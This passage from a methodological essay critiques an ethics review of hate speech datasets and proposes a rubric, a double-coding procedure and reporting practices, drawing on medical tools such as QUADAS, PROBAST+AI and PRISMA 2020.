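| 1. Well-being | A stated contribution, and ideally a clear benefit to target groups | 4.2% | 68.8% | 27.1% |
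| 2. Human-centred values | Annotators from relevant cultural or linguistic backgrounds | 6.3% | 58.3% | 35.4% |
| 3. Fairness | Discussion of biases, limitations or data quality | 0.0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 4. Privacy and security | De-identified data or restricted access | 39.6% | 43.8% | 16.7% |
| 5. Reliability | Available documentation, such as a peer-reviewed paper | 81.3% | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| 6. Transparency | Disclosures and details about the annotators | 2.1% | 33.3% | 64.6% |
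| 7. Interrogation | A listing on Papers with Code, an index of research code and data, or use in a shared competition | 52.1% | 35.4% | 12.5% |
| 8. Accountability | Design with the people affected, or ethics approval | 0.0% | 4.2% | 95.8% |

Wong concludes that researchers consistently meet the principles of reliability, interrogation and privacy, and that accountability and fairness need the most attention. "Consistently" overstates the result for privacy, since only 19 of the 48 systems met that principle and eight showed no evidence of meeting it.

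Only one project, by Chung and colleagues (2019), developed its data together with target groups. It collected hateful messages and responses to them, and it accounts for two of the 48 systems. These two are the only ones with full marks for well-being and the only ones with any credit for accountability.

### Which principle is which?

Four of the principles change their names or numbers within the paper:

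| | In the definitions | In the results | In the ethics statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle 1 | Human-centred values | Well-being | Well-being |
| Principle 2 | Transparency | Human-centred values | Human-centred values |
| Principle 3 | Well-being | Fairness | Fairness |
| Principle 6 | Fairness | Fairness | Transparency |

The last column has nearly the same eight principles, in the same order, as the Australian list in the *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government*. Wong may have switched from one numbering to another while writing, though this is only a guess.

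The 4.2% figure for Principle 1 is the share of systems that met the standard for well-being, although the definitions list Principle 1 as human-centred values. The results make this clear because Wong gave credit for stating a contribution. Principle 2 can be identified the same way, from evidence about who labelled the data.

Other errors are easier to correct. The text gives 33.3% as the share of systems that met the fairness principle, but these met it only partially, and none met it fully. For human-centred values, the text gives 56.3% as the share that partially met the principle, while the table and the individual scores both give 58.3%. The abstract refers to 37 publications and the appendix lists 37, but the main text refers to 38.

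### Two principles, nearly one set of scores

Of the 48 systems, 46 received the same score for fairness as for transparency. The exceptions are a German dataset by Bretschneider, which scored 0 for fairness and 1 for transparency, and an Indonesian one by Alfina and colleagues, which scored 1 for fairness and 2 for transparency.

Cohen's kappa can measure this overlap if we treat the two principles as two annotators who rated the same systems. Their scores match for 46 of the 48 systems, an observed agreement of 0.958. Given how often Wong used each score, they would match by chance for 54.2% of systems, so kappa is (0.958 − 0.542) / (1 − 0.542), or about 0.91. The scores for human-centred values and transparency match for only 19 of the 48 systems, although both depend partly on information about annotators.

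The overlap may come from how the principles are defined. Wong's definition of transparency includes details of the research design, possible biases, problems with data quality and profiles of the annotators. In the results, however, discussion of biases and data quality counts towards fairness, while disclosures and annotator details count towards transparency. Both scores therefore seem to measure parts of the same principle.

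Under Wong's definition, a fair system should be accessible to vulnerable communities and should not reinforce prejudice against them. Suitable evidence would include tests for social bias, or a version that people can use without writing code. Wong mentions access in the discussion section, saying that no system fully met the principle because most teams released only training data. But that would apply to nearly every system in the sample, so it can't explain why a third of them received partial credit.

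Chung and colleagues worked with the groups under attack, but their data still scored 0 for fairness, which shows how far the rating is from the definition. The score makes sense if it measures whether a paper discusses its limitations, but not if it measures whether a system includes marginalised people.

Wong anticipated some overlap and notes that fairness is correlated with transparency and accountability. In the conclusion, though, Wong treats fairness as a separate problem and names it as one of the two principles most in need of attention. Fairness had 32 scores of 0 and transparency had 31, so a different score for one system could have changed which of them Wong singled out.

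### Counting publications instead of datasets

Eight publications each introduced two or three datasets, and together they account for 19 of the 48 systems. Wong warns that systems from the same publication may appear to have duplicate results. Their scores are identical in all but one case, so a paper with three datasets has about three times the influence of a paper with one.

Counting each publication once changes the result for the interrogation principle the most. The share that met it falls from 52.1% of systems to 45.9% of publications (17 of 37), no longer a majority. The share with no evidence of well-being falls from 27.1% to 21.6%, and the share that met the reliability principle rises from 81.3% to 83.8%. The result for accountability barely changes, with no evidence for 36 of the 37 publications.

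The overall pattern therefore holds after the recount. Neither way of counting is wrong, but much of the evidence Wong used, such as a discussion of limitations, comes from the paper as a whole rather than from each dataset. Counting three datasets from one paper as three independent observations makes the sample look larger than it is.

### What earned a high score

Wong defines a reliable system as one that works consistently, precisely and repeatably, but judged it mostly by the available documentation. Wong attributes the high scores to peer review, which all the publications supposedly had to pass. No system scored 0, which would have been hard because every system in the sample had a publication.

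Peer reviewers rarely rebuild a dataset or retrain a detector. Waseem and Hovy's dataset received full marks for reliability, although two people wrote most of the hateful tweets that were still available in 2018. Founta and colleagues' dataset also received full marks, although its creators enlarged it after publication.

Jahan and Oussalah are less positive about the datasets they reviewed, which include all of Wong's. They complain of missing label definitions and agreement figures, and cite a finding by Poletto and colleagues that only about two-thirds of datasets report agreement, guidelines, definitions and examples. Wong gives publishing identifiers without text as an example of good privacy practice, but does not discuss how this makes work harder to repeat when tweets disappear. Waseem and Hovy's dataset scored 2 for both privacy and reliability.

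The evidence for interrogation also fell short of the definition, which says people should have an effective way to challenge a system. A shared competition lets researchers compare detectors and find their weaknesses, but it doesn't help the person who wrote the Norlander post find out why a platform removed a joke about bicycles. The 52.1% is better understood as the share of datasets that researchers can easily find or have used in competitions.

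For accountability, Wong writes that researchers rarely obtained ethics approval. Publications and repositories can show only that they rarely reported it.

### One set of ratings

Wong describes the ratings as subjective and does not report a second set by another person. The paper also gives no rule for deciding when "some" evidence becomes "good" evidence. Readers therefore cannot tell how closely a second rater would have agreed with the scores.

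A few pairs of scores are hard to reconcile. According to Wong's appendix, Davidson and colleagues and Founta and colleagues both recruited annotators through CrowdFlower. Davidson and colleagues received partial credit for human-centred values, while Founta and colleagues received none. Yet the Davidson paper does not give the annotators' location, background or training, details that might have justified the credit.

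This is part of a wider inconsistency. Wong's text implies that the 17 systems with no credit for human-centred values relied on anonymous crowdsourcing, but the appendix lists only 14 of them as using crowdsourcing platforms. Of the other three, two had teams that recruited annotators directly, and there is no information on the third. Another nine systems used crowdsourcing platforms but received partial credit, which some of them may have deserved.

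Alfina and colleagues' dataset received the only full mark for transparency because the paper profiles its annotators in detail, but it got 0 for human-centred values, a score that depends on who the annotators were. The profiles might show that the annotators were unsuitable, but Wong does not explain the 0.

Mandl and colleagues produced three datasets for one competition, in English, German and Hindi. The English one scored 0 for privacy and the other two scored 1. This is the only case in which datasets from the same publication received different scores. The team may have released the datasets differently, or the rater may have judged the same practice inconsistently.

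Some of the scores make sense given how the data were released. Davidson and colleagues' system scored 0 for privacy, which fits the Hugging Face copy of their data, where, according to the dataset card, usernames are not anonymised. Founta and colleagues' system scored 2, which fits their release of tweet identifiers without text.

Readers would need Wong's notes to settle the doubtful cases, and those are available only on request. According to the ethics statement, the paper leaves out the complete evaluations of individual systems because they could damage reputations. But the appendix lists all eight scores for every system next to its authors' names, so the paper exposes the teams to criticism without giving them the reasons for it.

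### Which paper was rated?

For two of the systems, it isn't clear that Wong rated the right document. The first is the German dataset of 5,836 Facebook comments, which Wong cites as a 2016 doctoral thesis by Bretschneider called "Detecting cyberbullying in online communities". That is the title of a 2016 conference paper by Bretschneider and Peters about people who repeatedly harass the same victim. Bretschneider's thesis dates from 2017 and has a German title, *Detektion von Directed Hate Speech, Online Harassment und Cyberbullying in Online Communities*.

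The Facebook comments come from a different 2017 paper, Bretschneider and Peters's *Detecting Offensive Statements towards Foreigners in Social Media*. Its three sets of comments total 5,836. The confusion matters because the system is one of only three with full marks for human-centred values. When describing how they built the dataset, Bretschneider and Peters refer to the annotators only as two human experts and do not mention whether either had any connection to the foreigners and refugees under attack.

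Wong inherited the second problem. Jahan and Oussalah list 3,977 tweets under the name of a 2018 competition on identifying misogyny, but credit them to a 2017 paper by Jha and Mamidi. The *Misogyny identification* page on ODESIA's benchmarking site credits the competition to Fersini, Rosso and Anzovino. Wong repeats the credit to Jha and Mamidi, and gives these tweets the same eight scores as a dataset of 712 tweets from the same paper. If the tweets do come from the competition, the scores probably describe the wrong team's work. Under Wong's own criterion, the dataset would also have received full marks for interrogation instead of partial credit.

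Wong did correct other mistakes in the source tables. Jahan and Oussalah give the online game League of Legends as the source of one German and one French dataset, and Wong changed both to Twitter. But Wong also introduced an error, giving the size of Basile and colleagues' dataset as 14,100 posts, the same as the dataset in the row above, whereas Jahan and Oussalah give 13,000. The error has no obvious effect on the ratings.

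### Old papers and new standards

All 37 publications appeared before Behera and colleagues published the principles in December 2022. Ten of them came out in 2016 or 2017, by Wong's dates, before anyone had proposed datasheets or data statements. Those teams can't fairly be blamed for not using either format, but they could still have described their annotators or discussed bias.

If the age of the papers explained the low transparency scores, later papers should have done better. They did not:

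| Year | Publications | Partially or fully met the transparency principle |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| 2018 | 14 | 6 (43%) |
| 2019–2020 | 13 | 3 (23%) |

The numbers are too small to show that transparency was getting worse, and new practices take years to spread, so even the 2020 papers may have come early in their adoption. But the oldest papers did not lower the average. The more serious limit is that the sample stops in 2020, so it cannot show how researchers document datasets now.

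### Which conclusions hold up

The finding on accountability is the most reliable, provided it is read as a finding about what papers report. *Web(er) of Hate* also found, in a much larger sample, that few papers mention ethics approval. The low transparency scores are plausible too, since both that review and *HatePRISM* found that papers often leave out basic facts about annotators.

Other research does not support treating the high reliability scores as evidence that the datasets or detectors work consistently. The fairness figure adds little information beyond the transparency figure. The privacy scores look reasonable where outsiders can check them, but the main reviews of documentation contain no comparable total.

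These faults matter less for Wong's purpose, which was to encourage researchers to reflect on their own practice. The paper could lead a researcher to work with a target group, for example, whether the true figure for transparency is 2% or 10%. Wong does not rank the systems and says the aim is not to punish their developers. Wong also acknowledges that the sample does not represent the whole field, that the ratings reflect personal experience and that another ethical framework might give different results, and invites others to repeat the exercise from their own perspectives.

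The ratings are much weaker evidence about why policymakers and charities make so little use of the research. Wong argues in the abstract that the absence of ethical frameworks contributed, but accepts in the conclusion that the review cannot determine the cause. To test the idea, one would check whether policymakers make more use of systems that score well. Wong's sample is poorly suited to testing this for accountability, because only one of the 37 publications received any credit for it.

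## How can a review apply the same criteria to every system?

A review is easier to trust if its authors fixed their rules before reading most of the papers, and if two people who follow those rules separately reach much the same ratings. A workable order is:

1. Fix the question.
2. Choose the unit: a paper, a dataset, a trained model or a single result.
3. Set the search and the inclusion rules.
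4. Write the rubric, with the evidence that each rating needs.
5. Pilot it on a few very different papers, and revise it.
6. Have two people code every paper independently.
7. Measure their agreement on each criterion.
8. Settle the differences, and keep the original codes.
9. Analyse the results criterion by criterion.

Late changes are expensive. If the coders redefine "annotator background" after 200 papers, someone has to read those 200 papers again.

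### The question, the unit and the search

Coders can work with the question "What share of dataset papers from 2020 to 2025 quote the definition that annotators applied?" because it specifies which papers to find and what counts as a yes. "How well documented are hate speech detectors?" is too vague to code. Someone choosing a detector for a forum needs a different question, such as whether published error rates are believable for forum posts.

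The unit a review records depends on the question, since ethics approval usually belongs to a paper, annotator agreement to a dataset and a threshold to a model. Yu and colleagues used a coding form with separate blocks for the paper, its datasets and their target groups, so they could record a paper's facts once even if it introduced three datasets. Wong's review used only datasets, so it counted such facts several times. *Web(er) of Hate* also counted datasets, but with a rule that datasets from the same paper counted separately if their sources and collection methods differed. It counted ETHOS, which has two sources, once because the rest of the process was the same.

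Three existing reviews found and coded their papers in very different ways:

| | Yu and colleagues | *Web(er) of Hate* | *HatePRISM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Keyword queries in Scopus, the ACM Digital Library and the ACL Anthology | A public catalogue of 124 papers, plus three pages of results from each of three Google Scholar searches | Selection by language, citations and venue |
| Sample | 341 papers, from 2,533 search results | 135 datasets | 38 papers |
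| Coding | Three coders filled in the form | Manual, with some of the datasets' goals inferred from context | PhD students and postdocs answered 34 questions |
| Agreement between coders | Kappa above 0.8, for screening | None in the main text | None in the main text |

Each query by Yu and colleagues combined up to four groups of words: a topic such as "hate" or "troll", a type of content such as "message", a word for a dataset, and a source such as "online". A paper had to match every group. They then screened titles, abstracts and full texts in turn. If a title left them unsure, they kept the paper for the next stage, which is sensible because nobody looks again at a paper wrongly excluded at the start.

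In Scopus, adding the words for sources greatly increased the number of results, so the team left them out of that search. An extra condition joined with AND cannot add results, so Scopus probably did not process the query as they intended. Testing a query on papers it should find is a good way to catch such problems. Yu and colleagues checked their results this way against the catalogue that *Web(er) of Hate* later used, and added the only three papers that were missing.

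The same comparison exposes a weakness in *Web(er) of Hate*, whose older datasets are probably the better-known ones. Even in 2025 the catalogue listed only 124 papers, little more than a third of the number that Yu and colleagues had found by March 2022. For work since 2023, the team used three searches of three pages each, which give about 90 results at ten a page, ranked by Google. The team reduced personalisation by searching in a private window and comparing several national versions of the site, but anyone repeating the search next year may get different papers.

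*HatePRISM* can show what influential papers do, but its percentages do not describe the whole field. A random sample of the same size would let a review estimate the field's percentages and report how uncertain they are. If 25 of 38 randomly chosen papers defined hate speech, the 95% confidence interval for the field would be wide, at about 50% to 79%. A team without time to code 341 papers could code a random sample of them instead of the most cited.

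### What medicine offers

Medical researchers have built tools for rating the studies they review. QUADAS (2003) is for studies of diagnostic tests. Its second version appeared in 2011 and its third in February 2026. PROBAST (2019) is for studies of models that predict disease, and *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updated it to cover machine learning.

Current tools rely on signalling questions, which are narrow questions that the coder answers before making a broader judgement. Two examples from the *Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies-2 (QUADAS-2) checklist* are whether the study enrolled a random or consecutive sample of patients and whether the researchers set the test's threshold in advance. The coder uses the answers to judge the risk of bias in each part of the study.

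PROBAST+AI has 34 signalling questions in four areas: participants and data sources, predictors (the model's inputs), the outcome it predicts, and the analysis. Coders answer each one "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no", "no information" or "not applicable". Sixteen questions concern how a team developed the model and lead to a rating of quality. The other 18 concern how a team tested it and lead to a rating of risk of bias. Moons and colleagues separate the two because a good study can test a poor model. A detector trained on 500 posts may be weak, but a test on a large random sample could still measure accurately how weak it is.

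Risk of bias is the potential for systematic error in the reported performance, in either direction, and is different from poor reporting. A paper may state openly that the team chose the threshold with the best F1 on the test posts. The reporting is good, but the F1 is still slightly too high. Another paper may not mention duplicates even though the team removed them all. Coders who give one mark for both problems cannot tell these papers apart.

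Coders also rate applicability, or how well a study fits the review's question. Applicability matters more for hate speech than for most diseases because the correct label depends on the definition. A sound evaluation based on Twitter's policy may be of little use to a forum that bans jokes about Norlanders.

In the latest version of QUADAS, coders rate each accuracy estimate instead of each study (*Quadas-3*, 2026). A detector tested on its own team's data and on someone else's would get two ratings. The results should be rated separately because the second is usually more believable. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers also begin by describing an ideal study for each of their questions. For a forum, the ideal study could use a random sample of posts, labelled under the forum's policy by trained people who cannot see the detector's scores, with the threshold fixed beforehand.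 Coders can then check where each real study falls short of this ideal.

Many of the medical questions have a direct equivalent for text, but some do not:

| Medical question | Equivalent for hate speech | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the study enrol a random or consecutive sample? | Are the test posts a random sample from the platform? | Yes |
| Did it avoid a case–control design, which recruits sick and healthy people separately? | Did the team avoid collecting hateful and harmless posts separately? | Yes |
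| Did the researchers set the threshold in advance? | Did the team choose it without using the test posts? | Yes |
| Did the team avoid data leakage? | Are duplicates, and posts by the same author, on one side of the split? | Yes |
| Did the team test on data without any correction for rare outcomes? | Did it leave the test set out of any oversampling? | Yes |
| Were the predictors available when the model would be used? | Does the detector rely on replies that arrive later? | Only if it uses context |
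| Did people assess the outcome without knowing the predictors? | Did annotators label the post without reading it? | No |
| Was the time between measuring predictors and outcome appropriate? | Did annotators label the post soon enough? | Rarely |

The seventh question fails because annotators can judge only the text, which is also the model's input. A better question would be whether annotators labelled posts without seeing a detector's output. The original QUADAS had a related question about whether the test under study formed part of the reference standard, the method that determines who is ill. That question is relevant to hate speech too, because in Becker and colleagues' replication of HateBench, an OpenAI model labelled the texts and OpenAI's own detector ranked first.

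An AI version of QUADAS is also in development. Guni, Sounderajah and colleagues (2024) published a plan for it in *Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI*. *Application of artificial intelligence in X-ray imaging analysis for knee arthroplasty* used QUADAS-2 because the AI version was still a draft. PROBAST+AI is finished, and *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* applied it to models that detect suicide risk from social media data, a task fairly close to hate speech detection. One study in that review did well on participants, predictors and outcome but was unclear on analysis, so its overall risk of bias was unclear.

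*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a general checklist for machine learning, with 32 items in eight modules that run from the study's goals to its limitations. Kapoor and colleagues wrote it for research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. That would include a study that uses a detector to measure hate on a platform but not a paper that proposes a better classifier for a benchmark, although they think some items could still help with such a paper.

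In two REFORMS items that work well together, authors state which population their claim is about and justify treating their data as representative of it. A team that estimated the amount of hate in German tweets from a search for slurs would struggle to justify treating those tweets as representative. The checklist is general enough for any field, so a hate speech review has to add its own items on target groups and annotators' backgrounds. REFORMS covers reporting, so a completed copy does not show that a result is unbiased.

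Kapoor and colleagues mention a review that excluded papers that did not comply with a medical reporting checklist. This can suit a review of results, but a review of documentation can't do it because it would exclude the papers it is supposed to count.

### A rubric with twelve items

This rubric has nine items on reporting and three on risk of bias. Each item covers one subject and defines the evidence for each rating precisely enough for two people to look for the same thing.

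| Reporting item | Full | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition | The definition annotators applied, quoted | A citation or loose description |
| 2. Selection | Enough detail to repeat the search or sampling | The method, without all the terms, versions or sources |
| 3. Dates | When people wrote the posts and when the team collected them | One of the two |
| 4. Annotators | Number, recruitment and background | Some of these |
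| 5. Agreement | A figure and the name of the statistic | A figure alone |
| 6. Merging | The rule for final labels, and what happened to disputed posts | The rule alone |
| 7. Target groups | The number or share of hateful posts about each group | Figures for some groups |
| 8. Ethics review | Approval, exemption or a statement that there was no review | A discussion of ethics that does not mention review |
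| 9. Threshold | Its value and the posts used to choose it | The value alone |

| Risk-of-bias item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| 10. Overlap | The team separated training and test posts before any copying or learning | Test posts or their labels reached the training stage |
| 11. Source of labels | Independent of the detector and its developer | The detector or a related model helped to label the test posts |
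| 12. Test posts | A random sample of the posts that the claim covers | A keyword search, or a fixed share of hateful posts |

Items 10 to 12 can also be "unclear". For the reporting items, coders need three further codes:

- **Not reported** means that the coder searched the paper, its appendices and its repository and found nothing.
- **Not applicable** means that the item has no sensible answer. If one person labelled every post, there is no agreement to report.
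- **Could not be determined** means that the search has not settled the matter. The wording may be ambiguous, a link may be dead, or the coder may still have a file to check.

If the code is "not reported", the coder should list the places searched. For every other code, the coder should copy the relevant sentence into the coding sheet. A second person can then check a rating in a minute or two without rereading the paper. The review also needs a cutoff date for repository changes, since some teams add data or instructions years later.

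Röttger and colleagues found that a short definition barely improved agreement among annotators, so a rating of "full" on item 1 is weak evidence that annotators applied the same standard. A longer rubric could have a separate item for the complete annotation instructions.

### Piloting and double coding

*Piloting QUADAS-3* (2025) describes how the tool's developers tested it in four steps and revised it after each one. They applied it to five papers themselves and then had 16 people try it at a conference. Seven researchers described their thoughts aloud while using it, and another seven used it in real reviews and answered a survey. A small review team can copy the least demanding parts by having two coders think aloud over five papers, including an old one, a recent one and one that only reuses other people's data. If a coder is unsure whether something meets a criterion, the rubric needs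 another sentence to make that clear.

After the pilot, two people code every paper without seeing each other's answers. Their agreement should be measured for each criterion, because an overall figure can hide a bad one. Suppose they rate 40 papers on two items as reported or not reported:

| Item | Both say reported | Both say not reported | They differ | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
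| Platform | 38 | 0 | 2 | 95% | −0.03 |
| Annotators' background | 16 | 14 | 10 | 75% | 0.50 |

The coders disagree on two papers in the first row, one in each direction, and on ten in the second, five in each direction. Overall agreement of 85% makes the coding look more consistent than it is for annotators, where the coders disagree on a quarter of the papers. Kappa alone would understate agreement about the platform, where it is close to zero only because nearly every paper names one. A review should therefore publish both percentage agreement and kappa for every item.

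Yu and colleagues report a kappa for decisions about which papers to include, but this does not guarantee agreement about what the papers contain. Their coders often could not tell whether a paper only mentioned a target group in its definition or also took steps to capture it, and they sometimes disagreed. The team merged these two items for all 341 papers and kept them separate only for the 15 datasets in their comparison of definitions and labels. Three researchers coded those datasets independently and then discussed them until they agreed.

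*HatePRISM* asks questions that vary widely in difficulty. A reviewer can check whether a paper mentions payment with little more than a word search, but deciding whether the annotators were representative of the target groups takes judgement. A second coder would be most useful for that decision.

When coders differ, they should first compare the sentences they copied, since one may have missed an appendix. If they still disagree, a third person can decide. In *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a third person settled disagreements between two researchers, who had trained together on a scoring manual that the team had already tried out. If an item causes repeated trouble, the team should rewrite it and code it again for every paper. Agreement should be calculated from the codes before discussion, because afterwards it will be close to 100%.

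### Three papers, rated

The table applies the rubric to Davidson and colleagues' 2017 dataset paper, Agrawal and Awekar's 2018 detector, and *HateDay* (2024). The detector's rating concerns one result, its F1 of about 94 on Waseem and Hovy's tweets.

| Item | Davidson and colleagues (2017) | Agrawal and Awekar (2018) | *HateDay* (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition | Full | Not applicable | Full |
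| 2. Selection | Partial: no version of the word list | Not applicable | Full: random sample of one day's tweets |
| 3. Dates | Not reported | Not applicable | Full |
| 4. Annotators | Partial: three or more crowdworkers per tweet, background not given | Not applicable | Could not be determined |
| 5. Agreement | Partial: 92%, with no statistic named | Not applicable | Could not be determined |
| 6. Merging | Full: majority vote, other tweets dropped | Not applicable | Could not be determined |
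| 7. Target groups | Not reported | Not applicable | Full |
| 8. Ethics review | Not reported | Not applicable | Could not be determined |
| 9. Threshold | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 10. Overlap | Unclear: the public file does not show which tweets share an author | High: the team copied tweets before splitting the data | Low: newly labelled tweets |
| 11. Source of labels | Low: people | Low: people | Low: people |
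| 12. Test posts | High: every tweet contains a listed term | High: largely from a keyword search | Low: random sample |

These are one rater's first codes. "Could not be determined" marks an item for the second coder to look up and is not a criticism of *HateDay*.

Agrawal and Awekar reused existing data, so the first eight items do not apply to their paper. Coders should rate Waseem and Hovy's dataset separately and link the two ratings. Without the link, a detector could look better than it is because the faults in its data would appear only in the dataset's rating.

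The threshold item does not apply to any of the three, because the first two systems choose the highest-scoring of three classes and *HateDay* used average precision, which summarizes performance across all thresholds. A review that allowed only "reported" and "not reported" would have counted all three as failing to report a threshold.

The high rating for overlap depends on where the coder looked. Arango and colleagues found the copied tweets in the detector's code. A coder who had read only the paper would have had to choose "unclear". A review should therefore search the same kinds of source for every system. Otherwise, teams that publish their code will tend to get worse ratings than teams that publish only a paper.

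### Why a total misleads

Turning such a table into a score can mislead readers. Suppose "full" is worth two points, "partial" one and "not reported" none, and the total leaves out items that do not apply. Davidson and colleagues then get 7 points out of 16 for reporting, or 44%. *HateDay* gets 8 out of 16, or 50%, if "could not be determined" earns nothing, but 100% if the total leaves those items out too. Agrawal and Awekar get no score, although their result has the most serious known fault.

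Whiting, Harbord and Kleijnen (2005), in *No role for quality scores in systematic reviews of diagnostic accuracy studies*, examined this problem using 28 studies of ultrasound for a urinary condition in children, taken from a real review. Reviewers had already rated the studies on the 14 QUADAS items, and Whiting and colleagues added up those ratings in five ways. One method gave every item equal weight. Another gave part marks for "unclear". The other three weighted items by type, by published evidence or by one author's opinion.

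When the weights changed from equal to evidence-based, the best and worst studies mostly kept their ranks, but the ranks of those in the middle changed. With equal weights, a 1990 study by Bergius and colleagues scored 64%, the median for the 16 studies of one kind of ultrasound. With evidence-based weights, it scored 81% and ranked first.

The choice of scoring method also changed the apparent effect of study quality. In the same 16 studies, better studies seemed to find the test more accurate under four methods, but less accurate under the one that gave part marks for "unclear". Nearly all the confidence intervals included no effect, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. But a reviewer normally uses only one method and would not know that another gave a different answer. Whiting and colleagues recommend testing how each item relates to the results instead of using an overall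 score.

Adding up scores also lets strengths in one area offset a fatal weakness in another. For example, if a detector was tested on its own training posts, its results are not more believable because the paper names the agreement statistic.

In Moons and colleagues' method, coders judge each area and then the whole study rather than adding up a score. A single "no" does not automatically mean a high risk of bias. Some reviews use a fixed rule instead. In *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, any "no" or "probably no" put the whole area at high risk. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* rated a study as high risk overall if any area was. Such rules are easier to apply consistently, but they give a small fault the same weight as a large one. Two reviews with different rules could also give the same study different ratings.

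For hate speech, the most useful result is a table with a row for each system and a total for each item. Dataset creators can see what to fix from a total such as "nine of 40 papers give the dates of their posts", but not from an average score of 53%. If readers need a shortlist, the review can set a few minimum requirements for a particular use. For example, a platform might consider only detectors with a low risk of overlap and known error rates for the groups it wants to protect.

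### Old papers and newer norms

Some items cover information that few people expected papers to report in 2017. Datasheets and data statements did not appear until 2018, and NLP conferences introduced reproducibility checklists in 2020. Reviewers can still apply the same rubric to every paper if they separate two uses of the ratings.

Someone choosing a dataset today should judge old and new datasets by the same criteria. If nobody recorded when the tweets were written, the user lacks that information whether the paper came out in 2017 or 2026. Someone judging whether a team worked carefully should compare it with other teams from the same period. For that purpose, the rubric can list the year each item first appeared in a widely known standard, and the analysis can report papers from before and after that year separately. Suppose 2 of 20 older papers and 12 of 20 newer ones mention ethics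 review. Reporting only the combined figure of 35% would hide the increase from 10% to 60%.

Papers take time to write and publish, so a standard from 2018 could hardly have influenced one from early 2019. Allowing two years before judging papers by a new standard seems reasonable, but the number is arbitrary, and reviewers should check whether one or three years would change their conclusions.

A review can expect papers to report some details, such as collection dates, even without a template. The risk-of-bias items need no allowance for a system's age, because copying tweets before splitting the data inflated the detector's F1 in 2018 just as it would now.

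*Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the 2019 version of PROBAST instead of PROBAST+AI. Many of the studies it reviewed predated the newer version and did not report details such as safeguards against leakage, so ratings from PROBAST+AI would mostly have reflected missing information. The older tool also kept the results comparable with earlier reviews, but readers learn less about the faults that the newer questions were meant to find. A hate speech review would do better to keep the newer items and record the gaps as "not reported" or "unclear", because overlap between training and test posts has already overturned some of the field's best results.

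## What should the authors of a review disclose?

Even a review with a clear rubric and two careful coders is hard to check if its authors publish only the totals. Suppose they report that nine of 40 papers give the dates of their posts. To test that figure, a reader needs the list of 40 papers, the rule for what counts as a date, and the sentence that met that rule in each of the nine papers. To repeat the review a year later, the reader also needs the search strings and the papers the authors considered but left out.

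### What PRISMA 2020 covers

PRISMA is a checklist for reporting systematic reviews that began in medicine and has spread to other fields. Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021), in *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, published the current version, which has 27 items. They designed it mainly for reviews of health treatments, but many items suit other subjects. These matter most for detection systems:

| Items | What PRISMA 2020 covers | What to add for hate speech detection |
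|---|---|---|
| 5 | Rules for including and excluding studies | Whether datasets of merely offensive language count |
| 6, 7 | Every source, the date of the last search, and the full search for each source | The version of any dataset catalogue |
| 8, 9 | How many people screened and coded each paper, whether they worked independently, and any automation | Agreement figures for each item of the rubric |
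| 11, 18 | The rating tool, and the ratings of every study | The full rubric, and the passage behind each rating |
| 16 | The number of papers at each stage, and near misses with reasons | The same for datasets, if one paper can introduce several |
| 24 | Registration, the protocol and later changes | Which papers the team had already read |
| 25, 26 | Funding and competing interests | Who rated systems built by the review's own authors |
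| 27 | Whether forms, data and code are public | Replies from the systems' developers, if they agree |

The 2009 version only required authors to print the full search for one database. That is often too little, because teams adapt their queries to each database, as Yu and colleagues did for Scopus.

Near misses need only a line each, so Wong could have explained the three omitted datasets in three lines. But the reasons have to be specific. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* (Page, Moher and colleagues, 2021) advises against "no relevant outcome data", which could mean that a study never measured the outcome or that it measured the outcome but didn't report the result. "No usable dataset" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean that the paper didn't introduce a dataset or that the link to its dataset is dead.

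Kitchenham, Madeyski and Budgen wrote *SEGRESS*, a set of reporting guidelines for reviews in software engineering, after several studies had criticised how those reviews were reported. They drew on PRISMA 2020 and two of its extensions, and *Supplementary Material for SEGRESS* has explanations and examples for every item. A team reviewing hate speech detectors could reasonably use either PRISMA 2020 or SEGRESS.

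A review can follow the PRISMA checklist and still be poorly done. For example, a team could truthfully report that one person screened every paper in an afternoon. Page and colleagues say that nobody should use the checklist to judge how well a review was done.

### What registering a protocol adds

A protocol is the full plan for a review. A registration is a short public summary of that plan, and the register dates it and any later changes. PROSPERO, the best-known register, mainly accepts reviews with direct health outcomes, so a hate speech review would normally go to the Open Science Framework (OSF), a free repository for research materials.

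Registration lets readers compare a review's plan with its result. Suppose a team plans to count a paper as defining hate speech only if it quotes a definition, a rule that 24 of 40 papers would meet. Halfway through, the team decides that citing a definition is enough, and the count rises to 32. Either rule is defensible, but a reader who sees only the final paper will learn that 80% of papers define hate speech and won't know that the figure would have been 60% under the original rule.

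Plans often have to change, and Page and colleagues recommend reporting each amendment, the reason for it and the stage at which the team made it. The psychology review *The parent–child relationship and child shame and guilt* has a protocol registered on OSF in April 2021 and two amendments, from December 2022 and December 2023, each with its own link. *A Quality Assessment Instrument for Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2021) sets a stricter standard. For the top rating, an independent person must have validated the protocol, and the review's authors must justify every departure from it and discuss its effect.

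The registration date of a review doesn't show what the team already knew. Anyone qualified to review hate speech datasets has probably read the papers on the best-known ones, and may have written the rubric with those datasets' faults in mind. The team can at least list the papers it had read before registering and report whether the results change when those papers are excluded.

### How well published reviews do

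Computer scientists usually publish a search string, but the string often doesn't work. In *Search. Review. Repeat?*, Krüger, Lausberger and colleagues read 289 computer science reviews, of which 278 had searched a database automatically. Of these 278, 245 (88%) gave the full string, 18 gave only keywords and 15 gave neither. Few gave the versions adapted for each database or the date of the search.

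Li (2021), in *Stop Building Castles on a Swamp!*, went further and tried to rerun the searches of 311 software engineering reviews.

| Test | Reviews that passed |
|---|---|
| The search string still works in some form | 133 (43%) |
| It also works with the original fields and dates | 39 (13%) |
| It also returns a similar number of results | 15 (5%) |

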